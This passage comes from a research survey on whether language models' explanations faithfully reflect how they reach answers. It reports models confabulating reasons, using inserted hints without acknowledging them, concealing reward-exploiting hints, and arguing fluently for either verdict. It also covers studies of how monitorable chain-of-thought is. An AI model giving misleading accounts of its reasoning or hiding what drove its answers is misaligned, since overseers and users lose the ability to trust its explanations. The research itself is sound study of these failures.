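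The new search could add "not" as well as remove it. It could also use ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, to replace a word with its opposite or a noun with an unrelated one. On the same model, WT5-base, the old search took ten days and found contradictions for 2.2% of the e-SNLI test items, while the new one took 40 minutes and found them for 12.9%.

| Model | Dataset | Correct answers | Quality of explanations (0 to 1) | Items with a contradiction |
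| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NILE | e-SNLI | 90.7% | 0.80 | 3.13% |
| WT5-base | e-SNLI | 90.6% | 0.76 | 12.88% |
| WT5-base | CoS-E | 65.1% | 0.55 | 0.95% |
| CAGE | CoS-E | 61.4% | 0.43 | 0.42% |

Human judges scored the quality of each explanation by whether it justified the answer. WT5-base scored higher than CAGE, but the search found contradictions for more of WT5-base's items. Jang and colleagues concluded that better explanations do not necessarily mean fewer contradictions.

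The evidence for this is thin. CoS-E has only 950 test items, so the comparison is between about nine items and four. On e-SNLI, NILE had the better explanations and contradicted itself on far fewer items than WT5-base. But the contrary statements that the search tried succeeded more often on NILE (2.27%) than on WT5-base (1.70%), so the ranking depends on whether one counts items or attempts. Convincing explanations and high accuracy did not prevent contradictions, since WT5-base had both on e-SNLI and still contradicted itself on about one item in eight.

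Many of WT5-base's contradictions resembled those of the recurrent network. Given a premise about a man riding a dirt bike, it generated the explanation "A dirt bike is a motorbike." When the hypothesis changed from a man being "on a motorbike" to "riding a motorbike", it generated "A dirt bike is not a motorbike." In CoS-E, the search changed the wrong answer choices instead. WT5-base answered that a person who is good at sports is considered talented, but when "untalented" was among the choices, it chose that and generated a matching explanation.

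The researchers also added relevant facts from ConceptNet to the input, such as the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle. This reduced the share of items with contradictions in every comparison, but only from 12.9% to 11.5% for WT5-base on e-SNLI, a difference that could be due to chance. With the added fact, the model gave the correct explanation for both hypotheses about the dirt bike. But other contradictions remained, and some new ones appeared after the facts were added.

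### Does the explanation track the answer?

A model could be consistent and still give explanations unrelated to how it reaches its answers. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues therefore measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. They mostly used another T5 model as the observer, because people could not have judged enough examples.

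An explanation can help simply by giving the answer away. "The premise contradicts the hypothesis" tells the observer which label to expect but nothing about the reason. The researchers called this leakage, and counted an explanation as leaking if the observer could predict the answer from it without seeing the original sentences. They then calculated the score separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaged the two:

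gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

score = (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations) / 2

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer. The observer's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% on those 90 but falls from 70% to 50% on the other ten. Overall, the observer makes 16 more correct predictions, but the adjusted score is (20 − 20) / 2 = 0, because it weights the two groups equally and the explanations that didn't leak the answer were misleading.

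Hase and colleagues trained T5 to explain itself in four ways and compared the results with human explanations. The table gives the SNLI scores in percentage points, with margins of error.

| Source of the explanations | Score |
| --- | --- |
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 |
| One model answers and explains, without using its answer in the explanation | −15.8 ± 1.8 |
| One model answers, then explains that answer | 4.3 ± 4.1 |
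| One model explains, and a second uses the explanation to answer | 0.6 ± 0.9 |
| One model explains every possible answer, and a second chooses among them | 6.7 ± 4.5 |

Two of the methods did about as well as people, although the margins of error are wide. Both produced explanations for a particular answer, which may be why they helped the observer.

A good score also can't rule out confabulation, because a model that makes up a sensible reason for whatever answer it has chosen will often help an observer predict that answer. For example, "10:45 is earlier than 11:00" would help an observer predict the answer of the model that always picks the first train in the list. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *FRAME* that such measures capture only a narrow part of faithfulness and assume the observer reasons much like the model.

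Human ratings were also an unreliable check on explanations. Crowdworkers' ratings, from one to five, had little relation to the adjusted scores. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, instead looked inside T5 for a link between its answers and its explanations. They added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words and checked whether both got worse together. With moderate noise, T5 still answered "have fun" to a question about why people eat hamburgers with friends, and still gave a sensible explanation. With more noise, the answer became gibberish and the explanation became "a hamburger is a hamburger". Hiding the words most important for the answer also made the explanations worse, and vice versa.

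T5 passed both tests on every dataset in the study, so its answers and explanations evidently depended on some of the same information. Wiegreffe and colleagues called this necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Heavy noise might disrupt any two outputs of one network, and a reason made up to fit an answer would also depend on the words that determined the answer.

### Changing the input to test the reason

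A more direct test is to change something that affects the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) did this by inserting words into the input of models trained to explain themselves. With one method of choosing words, up to 46% of items had an insertion that changed the answer but did not appear in the new explanation. Combining two methods raised the maximum to 59%. These percentages count items where a search found at least one such word, so a randomly chosen word would cause the problem much less often.

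The problem also occurs in much larger models. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. The premise described an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and the hypothesis was that the man was outdoors. The model answered "neutral", explaining that he might be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it answered "entailment". Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of "greyish". The two explanations contradict each other, much like those about snowboarding.

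But such failures became less common with scale. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families and found that larger and more capable models explained themselves more faithfully by every measure they used. They warned that this might not hold where a model has an incentive to hide its reasons. On everyday questions, an accurate model's real reason is often the one people find convincing.

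Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, extended the observer test to 18 recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their observers, five other models, saw an answer and had to predict the model's answer to a similar but different case. This makes leakage less of a problem, because the explanation has to help with a case it was not written for. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

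(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the explanations raise observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they have removed 30% of the errors. The measured reductions ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to see both versions to notice that the stated principle had not determined the choice.

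## GPT-3's explanations of its own answers

WT5 and similar models learned to explain their answers from thousands of human-written reasons, while GPT-3 needed only a few explained examples in its prompt. In May 2022, Ye and Durrett used such prompts to check whether GPT-3's explanations agreed with the text it was given and whether they supported its answers.

Ye and Durrett tested the original GPT-3 (davinci), text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and OPT, an openly available Meta model with 175 billion parameters. They used 250 test items from each of three datasets, including e-SNLI and Adversarial HotpotQA. Each Adversarial HotpotQA question requires facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed with two misleading ones. They chose the items from this dataset so that GPT-3 had answered half of them correctly in an earlier run, which means a score near 50% on it mostly reflects the selection.

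They built the third dataset from short artificial sentences, so that they would know the correct reasoning for every item. One item has eight sentences in scrambled order, which contain these facts:

| Who does what | To whom | That person's job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jason helps | Christopher | typist |
| Kevin helps | Stephanie | tailor |
| James punches | Jonathan | tailor |
| Richard punches | Daniel | typist |

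The correct answer to the question "Who punches a typist?" is Richard. GPT-3 answered James, explaining that Jonathan is a typist and James punches Jonathan, but in the text Jonathan is a tailor. The explanation still has the right form, and a reader who had only skimmed the sentences might accept it.

With only answers in the prompt, davinci scored 49.5% on these items and text-davinci-001 scored 54.8%. A model would be right half the time if it found the two people who punch somebody and picked one at random, and these older models may have done something close to that. Ye and Durrett print four failures from this dataset, and all four fit this pattern. In each, the model chose someone who does what the question asks about, but to a person with the wrong job, and its explanation misstated that job.

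### Explaining before or after the answer

The prompts contained 6 to 32 solved examples, depending on the dataset. Some prompts gave only the answers, while others put an explanation before each answer or after it, as in "Mary, because Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle." Ye and Durrett ran every version at temperature 0 with three to five different sets of examples. The table shows the average accuracy.

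| Dataset | Model | Answer only | Explanation first | Explanation after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | OPT | 40.5% | 29.6% | 40.2% |
| | davinci | 49.5% | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| | text-davinci-001 | 54.8% | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| | text-davinci-002 | 72.0% | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| HotpotQA | OPT | 49.7% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| | davinci | 49.1% | 54.1% | 48.7% |
| | text-davinci-001 | 53.2% | 58.2% | 51.5% |
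| | text-davinci-002 | 77.7% | 82.4% | 77.2% |
| e-SNLI | OPT | 44.0% | 39.3% | 43.4% |
| | davinci | 43.3% | 40.4% | 48.7% |
| | text-davinci-001 | 56.8% | 41.8% | 59.4% |
| | text-davinci-002 | 69.1% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

When text-davinci-001 explained before answering, its score rose 3.7 points on the synthetic items and 5.0 on HotpotQA, but fell 15.0 points on e-SNLI. The two gains are not much larger than the variation between sets of examples. Only text-davinci-002 did better on all three datasets when it explained first.

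Ye and Durrett then checked the explanations themselves, using a program for the synthetic items. An explanation agreed with the text if both of its sentences appeared there word for word. It supported the answer if its names, verb and job matched the question and the answer. These results come from a single set of examples, so the accuracy figures differ slightly from the averages above.

| Model | Explanation | Right answers | Agrees with the text | Supports the answer |
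| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT | first | 30.0% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| | after | 39.6% | 64.0% | 81.2% |
| davinci | first | 46.8% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| | after | 52.4% | 52.4% | 83.2% |
| text-davinci-001 | first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| | after | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | first | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| | after | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |

When text-davinci-001 explained an answer after giving it, the explanation nearly always supported the answer but was true only about half the time. When it explained first, its explanations were faithful to the text more often but supported its answers less often.

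This is partly because only one person in each text fits the question, so an explanation of a wrong answer can't both agree with the text and support the answer. When text-davinci-001 answered first, it got 45.2% of the items wrong. Its explanations of those answers had to contradict either the text or the answer, and nearly all contradicted the text. Since 95.2% of all explanations supported the answer, at most 59.6% could have been true, counting the 54.8% given for right answers and the 4.8% that didn't support the answer.

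When GPT-3 wrote its explanation before its answer, it could copy two true sentences that were irrelevant to the question, such as that Christopher is a typist and that Jason helps him. Although 72.8% of its explanations were true, only 58.4% of its answers were right, so at least 14.4% of the explanations were true without supporting the answer.

Another of Ye and Durrett's experiments suggests that a model can give false explanations even when it has not yet given an answer. They swapped the two halves of the example explanations, so that "Daniel is a typist and Richard punches Daniel" became "Richard punches Daniel and Daniel is a typist". The contrast then disappeared, and text-davinci-001's explanations supported the answer about 98% of the time and agreed with the text about 53% of the time, whether they came before or after the answer.

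This is probably because the original pattern starts with the job, so the model can name a real typist and then copy a true sentence about that person, even one with the wrong verb. The swapped pattern starts with the verb, and once the model has written "James punches Jonathan and Jonathan is a", the question makes "typist" a very likely next word. HotpotQA didn't show the contrast either: text-davinci-001's explanations agreed with the text more often (79.6%) and supported the answer more often (91.2%) when they came before the answer.

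The answer about James came from a prompt that asked for the explanation before the answer, so the false statement about Jonathan's job may have contributed to the wrong answer. In another item, the model answered before explaining, so its false explanation could not have influenced the answer. Asked who calls a governor, it named Tiffany and then claimed that Nicholas, a musician whom Tiffany calls, was a governor.

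On e-SNLI, Ye and Durrett judged only whether the explanation supported the answer, because many explanations rely on general knowledge that the text can't confirm. When text-davinci-001 explained its answers afterwards, 98.8% of the explanations supported the answer, although only 62.0% of the answers were right. Some of the printed explanations are very weak arguments. One explanation for rejecting the statement that two sword fighters are both dead is that "it is impossible for two people to sword fight and both be dead".

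### Catching wrong answers

The false explanations were useful because they usually came with wrong answers. When text-davinci-001 explained its answers to the synthetic items afterwards, the explanation and the answer were either both correct or both wrong in 89.6% of cases. Ye and Durrett therefore checked the model's five most likely answers to each question and accepted the first one whose explanation agreed with the text. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

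This works so well partly because the dataset is artificial. If an explanation supports its answer and both of its sentences are in the text, the answer must be right, so the program was doing the checking that the model had failed to do. Real texts rarely allow word-for-word checks. For HotpotQA, Ye and Durrett used a rougher score:

sentence score = words of the sentence found in the best-matching paragraph / all words of the sentence

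The explanation gets the score of its worst sentence. If six of the eight words in one sentence appear in a paragraph, and all the words in the other sentence do, the explanation scores 0.75. The score is a weak test of truth. In one answer, text-davinci-001 gave 64 as the number of chapters in a manga series. The right number was 24, and 64 came from a paragraph about a different series. Since 64 was the only wrong word in the sentence, the overlap with the correct paragraph would still have been high.

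Even so, the score improved accuracy. For e-SNLI, Ye and Durrett combined a similar score with the probabilities the model gave to each label. With 128 labelled examples, this method reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for the probabilities alone and 56.8% for ordinary prompting. For HotpotQA, they used the combination to decide which questions the model should leave unanswered. Average accuracy over all possible cut-offs rose from 59.6% to 68.8%, and about half of that gain came from prompting for explanations.

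When text-davinci-002 gave its explanation before its answer, 8.4% of its explanations of the synthetic items contradicted the text, which was only eight short sentences long. The rate for text-davinci-001 was 27.2%.

### LaMDA on its own inventions

A well-known conversation from the same period shows a model explaining statements it had made up about itself. In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine published *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, an interview with Google's conversational model LaMDA, which he had come to regard as a person. An internal version of the document dates the interview to March 2022.

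Lemoine pointed out that LaMDA often described things it couldn't have done, such as being in a classroom, and asked whether it realised it was making up stories. LaMDA replied, "I am trying to empathize." When Lemoine asked what it meant by these untrue statements, it said it wanted to show that it understood a person's feeling, because it had felt much the same "when I was in a similar situation".

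The explanation therefore accounts for invented experiences by citing another experience, with no sign that this one was real. Elsewhere in the interview, LaMDA said that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family and that it meditated every day. As evidence that it had emotions, it said that anyone who looked at its code would find variables that keep track of them. Lemoine answered that the code was mostly a huge neural network and that nobody knew how to find such variables in it.

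The transcript is much weaker evidence than Ye and Durrett's experiments. Lemoine and a colleague joined several chat sessions into one and edited some of their own questions, including the one about making up stories, but left LaMDA's replies unchanged. Early on, Lemoine also told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted people to know it was sentient, which invited replies in that role. Readers can't tell from the transcript whether anything like a wish to empathise caused LaMDA to claim, falsely, that it had sat in a classroom.

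### False reasons and unfaithful ones

Neither of Ye and Durrett's checks measures faithfulness, which is whether an explanation gives the actual reason for the model's answer. If GPT-3 answered as it did because it mistook Jonathan for a typist, then "Jonathan is a typist" is a faithful explanation even though it is false. An explanation can also be true and pass both checks without being faithful, as when a model that always picks the first train cites correct arrival times to justify its choice.

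An explanation that doesn't support the answer is only a partial clue to how the model reached it. In one HotpotQA item, text-davinci-001 correctly stated that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, but then named Atzerodt as the older man. The explanation doesn't show whether the model compared the dates wrongly or based its answer on something it left out.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes later work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 internally. One part of the network estimates the rough size of the sum while other parts calculate more exactly. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, with a carried 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

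### Hints that go unmentioned

A simpler method is to add something to the prompt that can sway the answer, as in the tests with inserted words like "greyish". Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. The models wrote detailed reasoning for the wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options.

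Like Nisbett and Wilson with the stockings, the researchers knew about the influence because they had arranged the options themselves.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their design and repeats much of it. They took questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and added one of six kinds of hint. They then measured how often the model admitted using the hint:

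acknowledgement rate = changed answers where the reasoning credits the hint / answers that the hint changed

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Training that rewarded right answers raised the rate only modestly before it levelled off. When training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

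Young tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each kind of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and Young used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. The table leaves out hints given by reordering the options, which changed very few answers.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
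| --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in the Anthropic study. Young's possible explanations are that the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed since the first test.

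The results depend on the choice of judge. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, scored DeepSeek-R1 at 94.8%. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. No single percentage from these tests is therefore a firm measure of how honest a model's reasoning is, but both methods found many answers where the reasoning did not credit the hint.

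People who read only the final answer learn even less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the same models' reasoning and final answers separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 answers that followed a hint, these words appeared in the reasoning but not the final answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The search probably overestimates how often models acknowledged a hint, because it also counted common words such as "source" and "evaluation".

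Asking models directly whether they noticed a hint gives inconclusive evidence. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026), 11 models almost always said they had noticed a hint when asked afterwards. But when the prompt told models to look for hints, Mehta's program also recorded a mention in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. The models may have invented hints to satisfy the request, or the count may be flawed, since the program searched for the word "hint" and may have included replies that there was no hint.

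### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests don't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. So many factors influence a network's calculation that any explanation in ordinary language has to leave most of them out. An explanation might omit the professor's opinion and still accurately describe other steps that led to the answer.

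To test this, they took explanations that didn't mention a hint and replaced them with three dots. If the answer changed, the written reasoning must have contributed to it. This happened more than 20% of the time in many settings, and reached 60% in one. They also generated many explanations for each question to see whether any would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Google's small Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for other kinds of hint.

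The first result is good evidence that reasoning can matter even when it leaves out the hint. The second is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations, its chance of doing so at least once in 16 is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%

A user normally sees one explanation, and in this example it would omit the hint 87% of the time. Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness, so the two sides partly disagree about what "faithfulness" means. Under either definition, the omission is serious for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, because the hint changed the answer.

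Researchers also disagree about whether larger models' written reasoning is more faithful. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that larger models reasoned less faithfully on most of the tasks they studied. Siegel and colleagues later found the opposite, and Young found almost no relationship with size. The studies used different measures, which may explain much of the disagreement. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. A model that can answer an easy question without writing out its reasoning would do badly on that test, even if its written steps matched its internal ones.

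Task difficulty also affects what a model can leave out. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, science questions they could usually answer correctly. When a tag next to the question contained a wrong answer, every model chose that answer more often, and often didn't mention the tag. GPT-5.5 chose the wrong answer without mentioning the tag 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer when there was no tag.

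In another version, the models had to work out the hinted answer from a small calculation with letters and numbers. For most models, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it then fell to near the no-hint level. This fits Nye and colleagues' explanation for scratchpads, which is that a model that can't do a calculation in a single pass has to write it out where a reader can see it. But the experiment doesn't show whether the models couldn't decode the hint silently or were less willing to follow it once they had to spell it out.

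## GPT-3 justifying a statement and its negation

Ye and Durrett found that when GPT-3 explained an answer it had already given, the reason nearly always fit the answer, even if the answer was wrong. GPT-3 should therefore also have been able to give a fitting reason for the opposite answer. *Maieutic Prompting*, published by Jung, Qin and colleagues in May 2022, described a method based on this weakness. They had GPT-3 give reasons for and against a statement, then used the contradictions among the reasons to decide whether the statement was true.

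Jung and colleagues first checked GPT-3's ordinary explanations on 100 questions from CSQA 2.0, a collection of true-or-false questions about everyday knowledge, designed to mislead another model. Text-davinci-001 wrote an explanation for each question and then a verdict. The researchers reviewed the results by hand and found three faults.

| Fault | Share | Statement | GPT-3's explanation | Verdict |
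| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The explanation doesn't lead to the verdict | 41% | Smoke is not the source of fire | Smoke is a result of fire | False |
| A statement and its negation get the same verdict | 33% | One is a number that comes before zero | "One is ..." (the paper omits the rest) | True |
| | | One is a number that comes after zero | "One is ..." | True |
| GPT-3 rejects its own explanation | 35% | Butterflies fly with 3 wings | Butterflies have 4 wings | False |
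| | | Butterflies have 4 wings | There are two wings on either side of the body | False |

The shares add up to 109%, so some questions must have shown more than one fault. The last row of the table is an example, because two wings on each side make four, which supports the statement.

The explanation about smoke is true, but it supports the statement that GPT-3 rejected. "False" would have been the correct answer for "Smoke is the source of fire", so GPT-3 may have ignored the "not", as BERT did with robins.

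Strictly, "before zero" and "after zero" are opposites rather than a statement and its negation, because zero is neither. But no number can be both, so one of the two verdicts had to be wrong. A model that chose each verdict by coin toss would give a statement and its negation the same verdict half the time. GPT-3 did better, at 33%, though with a sample of 100 the margin of error is about nine points either way. The rate would probably be lower on questions not designed to mislead a model.

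### A reason for either verdict

In these tests GPT-3 gave its explanation before its answer. Jung and colleagues instead supplied the answer and had GPT-3 explain it. Given "War cannot have a tie? True, because", GPT-3 wrote that in a war "there's always a victor and a loser". When the answer supplied was "False, because", it wrote that there have been many wars where no victor was declared, as shown in *Maeutic Prompting*, a talk by Jung's co-author Welleck (2022).

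Each reason supports the verdict in front of it, and a reader who saw only one of them might well find it convincing. They contradict each other because of how a language model generates text. It estimates

p(reason | statement, verdict)

which is the probability of a reason given the statement and the verdict that precede it. Whether the verdict is correct doesn't enter into this directly. In the training text, "False, because" almost always introduces a reason why something is false. When the model chooses its own verdict, the reason that follows has to fit that word in the same way.

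Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, measured a consequence of this in two later models, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They posed 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, which are hard to answer without intermediate steps. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, were often wrong, and then made up facts to support the wrong answer. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

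ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when shown them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so the models seem to have had the information to avoid many of these mistakes. The figures may somewhat overstate what the models knew, since all the claims were false and a model that tended to say no would also have rejected them. But that tendency can't explain why the models made the claims in the first place.

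### Logical integrity

If GPT-3 can supply a reason for either verdict, the mere existence of a reason says little about which verdict is right. Jung and colleagues needed a way to tell reliable reasons from unreliable ones, and they used GPT-3's own verdicts on the reasons. They call a statement E logically integral if the model gives opposite verdicts on E and its negation:

E is true and not-E is false, or E is false and not-E is true

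The negation could be made by putting "It is wrong to say that" in front of the statement or by having GPT-3 rewrite it. In the example about war, GPT-3's reason for "True" fails the test, while its reason for "False" passes. In Welleck's version, GPT-3 accepted both the reason for "True", "Wars always have a victor and a loser", and its negation, "Wars do not always have a victor and a loser".

A statement that passes also gets a weight, which Jung and colleagues call belief:

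belief = (p(true | E) − p(true | not-E)) / (p(true | E) + p(true | not-E))

If GPT-3 gives "true" a probability of 0.9 after a statement and 0.3 after its negation, the belief is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. If it gives "true" a probability of 0.9 both times, the belief is zero, however confident each verdict looks on its own. The first version of the paper divided p(true | E) alone by the same sum, which would have given 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

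Neither the test nor the weight measures truth. A model that confidently labels a popular myth true and its negation false passes the test with a high belief weight.

### From a tree of reasons to a verdict

The program gives any reason that fails the test back to GPT-3 as a new statement, again with "True, because" and "False, because". When the reason was "Wars always have a victor and a loser", "False, because" produced "There can be cases where the loser is not clear", which passed. The reasons form a tree that starts from the original statement. Each branch ends at the first statement that passes, and the program discards any branch that hasn't produced one after two rounds.

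With the discarded branch removed, the example has the original claim and three reasons:

- Claim: War cannot have a tie.
- A: Wars always have a victor and a loser.
- B: There have been many wars where no victor was declared.
- C: There can be cases where the loser is not clear.

The program then lists constraints that a sensible set of verdicts should satisfy. B and C passed the test, so each should be true, with weights of 0.92 and 0.98 in the paper's first version. The other constraints concern how the statements bear on each other, and count 1 each:

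- If A is true, the claim is true.
- If B is true, the claim is false.
- If C is true, A is false.

An "if" constraint fails only when its first part is true and its second part is not. Four statements can be true or false in 16 combinations. For each combination, the program adds up the weights of the satisfied constraints, and it picks the highest total. Computer scientists know this as a weighted MAX-SAT problem, and standard software solves it. Here are four of the 16 totals:

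| Claim | A | B | C | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| false | false | true | true | 4.90 |
| true | false | false | true | 3.98 |
| true | false | true | true | 3.90 |
| true | true | false | false | 3.00 |

The first row satisfies every constraint, so the method labels the claim false, meaning a war can end in a tie. Labeling the claim true would lose at least 0.92 of the weight, by treating B as false even though GPT-3 had consistently accepted it.

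### How much the method helped

Jung and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of prompting on three datasets of true-or-false statements. Besides CSQA 2.0, they used Com2Sense, which tests common sense, and CREAK, which mixes common sense with facts ("Harry Potter can teach how to fly on a broomstick?"). Text-davinci-001 saw the same six solved examples each time. These are the scores on the development sets:

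| Method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prompting (verdict only) | 58.1% | 54.1% | 60.3% |
| Chain of thought | 61.6% | 59.6% | 64.8% |
| Majority verdict of several chains of thought | 61.4% | 60.8% | 70.5% |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5% | 69.5% | 85.2% |

The last row shows that GPT-3 knew more about these subjects than the first row suggests, where it scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Nobody had retrained the model, and it generated all the reasons itself, so it must have contained a good deal of usable knowledge. A single argument was a poor way to get at that knowledge, because GPT-3 could argue just as fluently for the wrong side. A majority vote over several arguments helped on CREAK but hardly at all on Com2Sense, which suggests that the gain in the last row came mostly from checking the arguments against each other.

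A separate model, a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI, did part of the checking by classifying which statements entailed or contradicted others. Without this verifier, the method estimated these links from GPT-3's probabilities. For example, if a reason was four times as likely after "False" as after "True", its link to "False" got a weight of 0.8. These estimates covered only a reason and the statement directly above it in the tree, while the verifier could also compare reasons on different branches.

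Accuracy on Com2Sense was 65.6% without the verifier. About half of the 14.4-point gain over standard prompting therefore depended on the verifier, a second model trained on the same sentence pairs from which BERT had learned to rely on overlapping words. When GPT-3 wrote its reasons without a verdict to justify, accuracy was 68.4%, so arguing for both sides added about four points.

Com2Sense also allows a check on consistency, because its statements come in pairs of similar wording, one true and one false. On the test set, the method judged 75.0% of the statements correctly, and got both members right in 68.7% of the pairs. If it got exactly one member right, it must have given both the same verdict. The share *x* of such pairs follows from

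75.0 = 68.7 + x / 2

so *x* is 12.6%. For UnifiedQA, a model with 3 billion parameters that had the benefit of fine-tuning, the corresponding scores were 71.3% and 51.3%, which makes *x* 40%. The two systems were almost equally accurate, but UnifiedQA contradicted itself about three times as often. In the remaining 18.7% of pairs, maieutic prompting got both statements wrong. Those verdicts were perfectly consistent, and no search for contradictions between them would have exposed the error.

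The method also took a lot of computation, since it could generate up to 18 reasons for a single statement and used further prompts to test each one. It worked only for questions with two possible answers. A person who asked GPT-3 an ordinary question still got one verdict and one reason.

### Yes to both questions

Later models have also justified contradictory verdicts under chain-of-thought prompting, which ought to reduce the problem because the verdict comes last and the reasoning doesn't have to defend it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, collected 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Exactly one answer in each pair is yes. They asked a model each question ten times, in separate conversations at temperature 0.7, with an instruction to think step by step.

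Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro usually answered yes when asked whether the novel *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, giving page counts of over 800 for *The Great Hunt* and about 700 for *House of Leaves*. When asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer than *The Great Hunt*, it also answered yes, with the same count for *House of Leaves* but only about 600 pages for *The Great Hunt*.

In other cases the facts stayed the same but the argument changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It gave the same answer in 198 of 200 attempts. But in 126 of 200 attempts it also answered that the salt flat is not south of the river, often arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

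To exclude ordinary slips, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points. For example, a model that answers yes nine times out of ten to one question and eight times out of ten to its reverse is 90% accurate on one and 20% on the other. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across all questions of that type, and its errors had to go in the same direction.

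The table gives the share of pairs that met these conditions. The last column comes from a second set of 2,650 pairs about places. This set asked which place was further north or south only when the two had nearly the same longitude, and which was further east or west only when they had nearly the same latitude. This made it harder to object that the comparisons were meaningless.

| Model | Main set | Places only |
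| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 9.06% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 4.72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 1.02% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | – |
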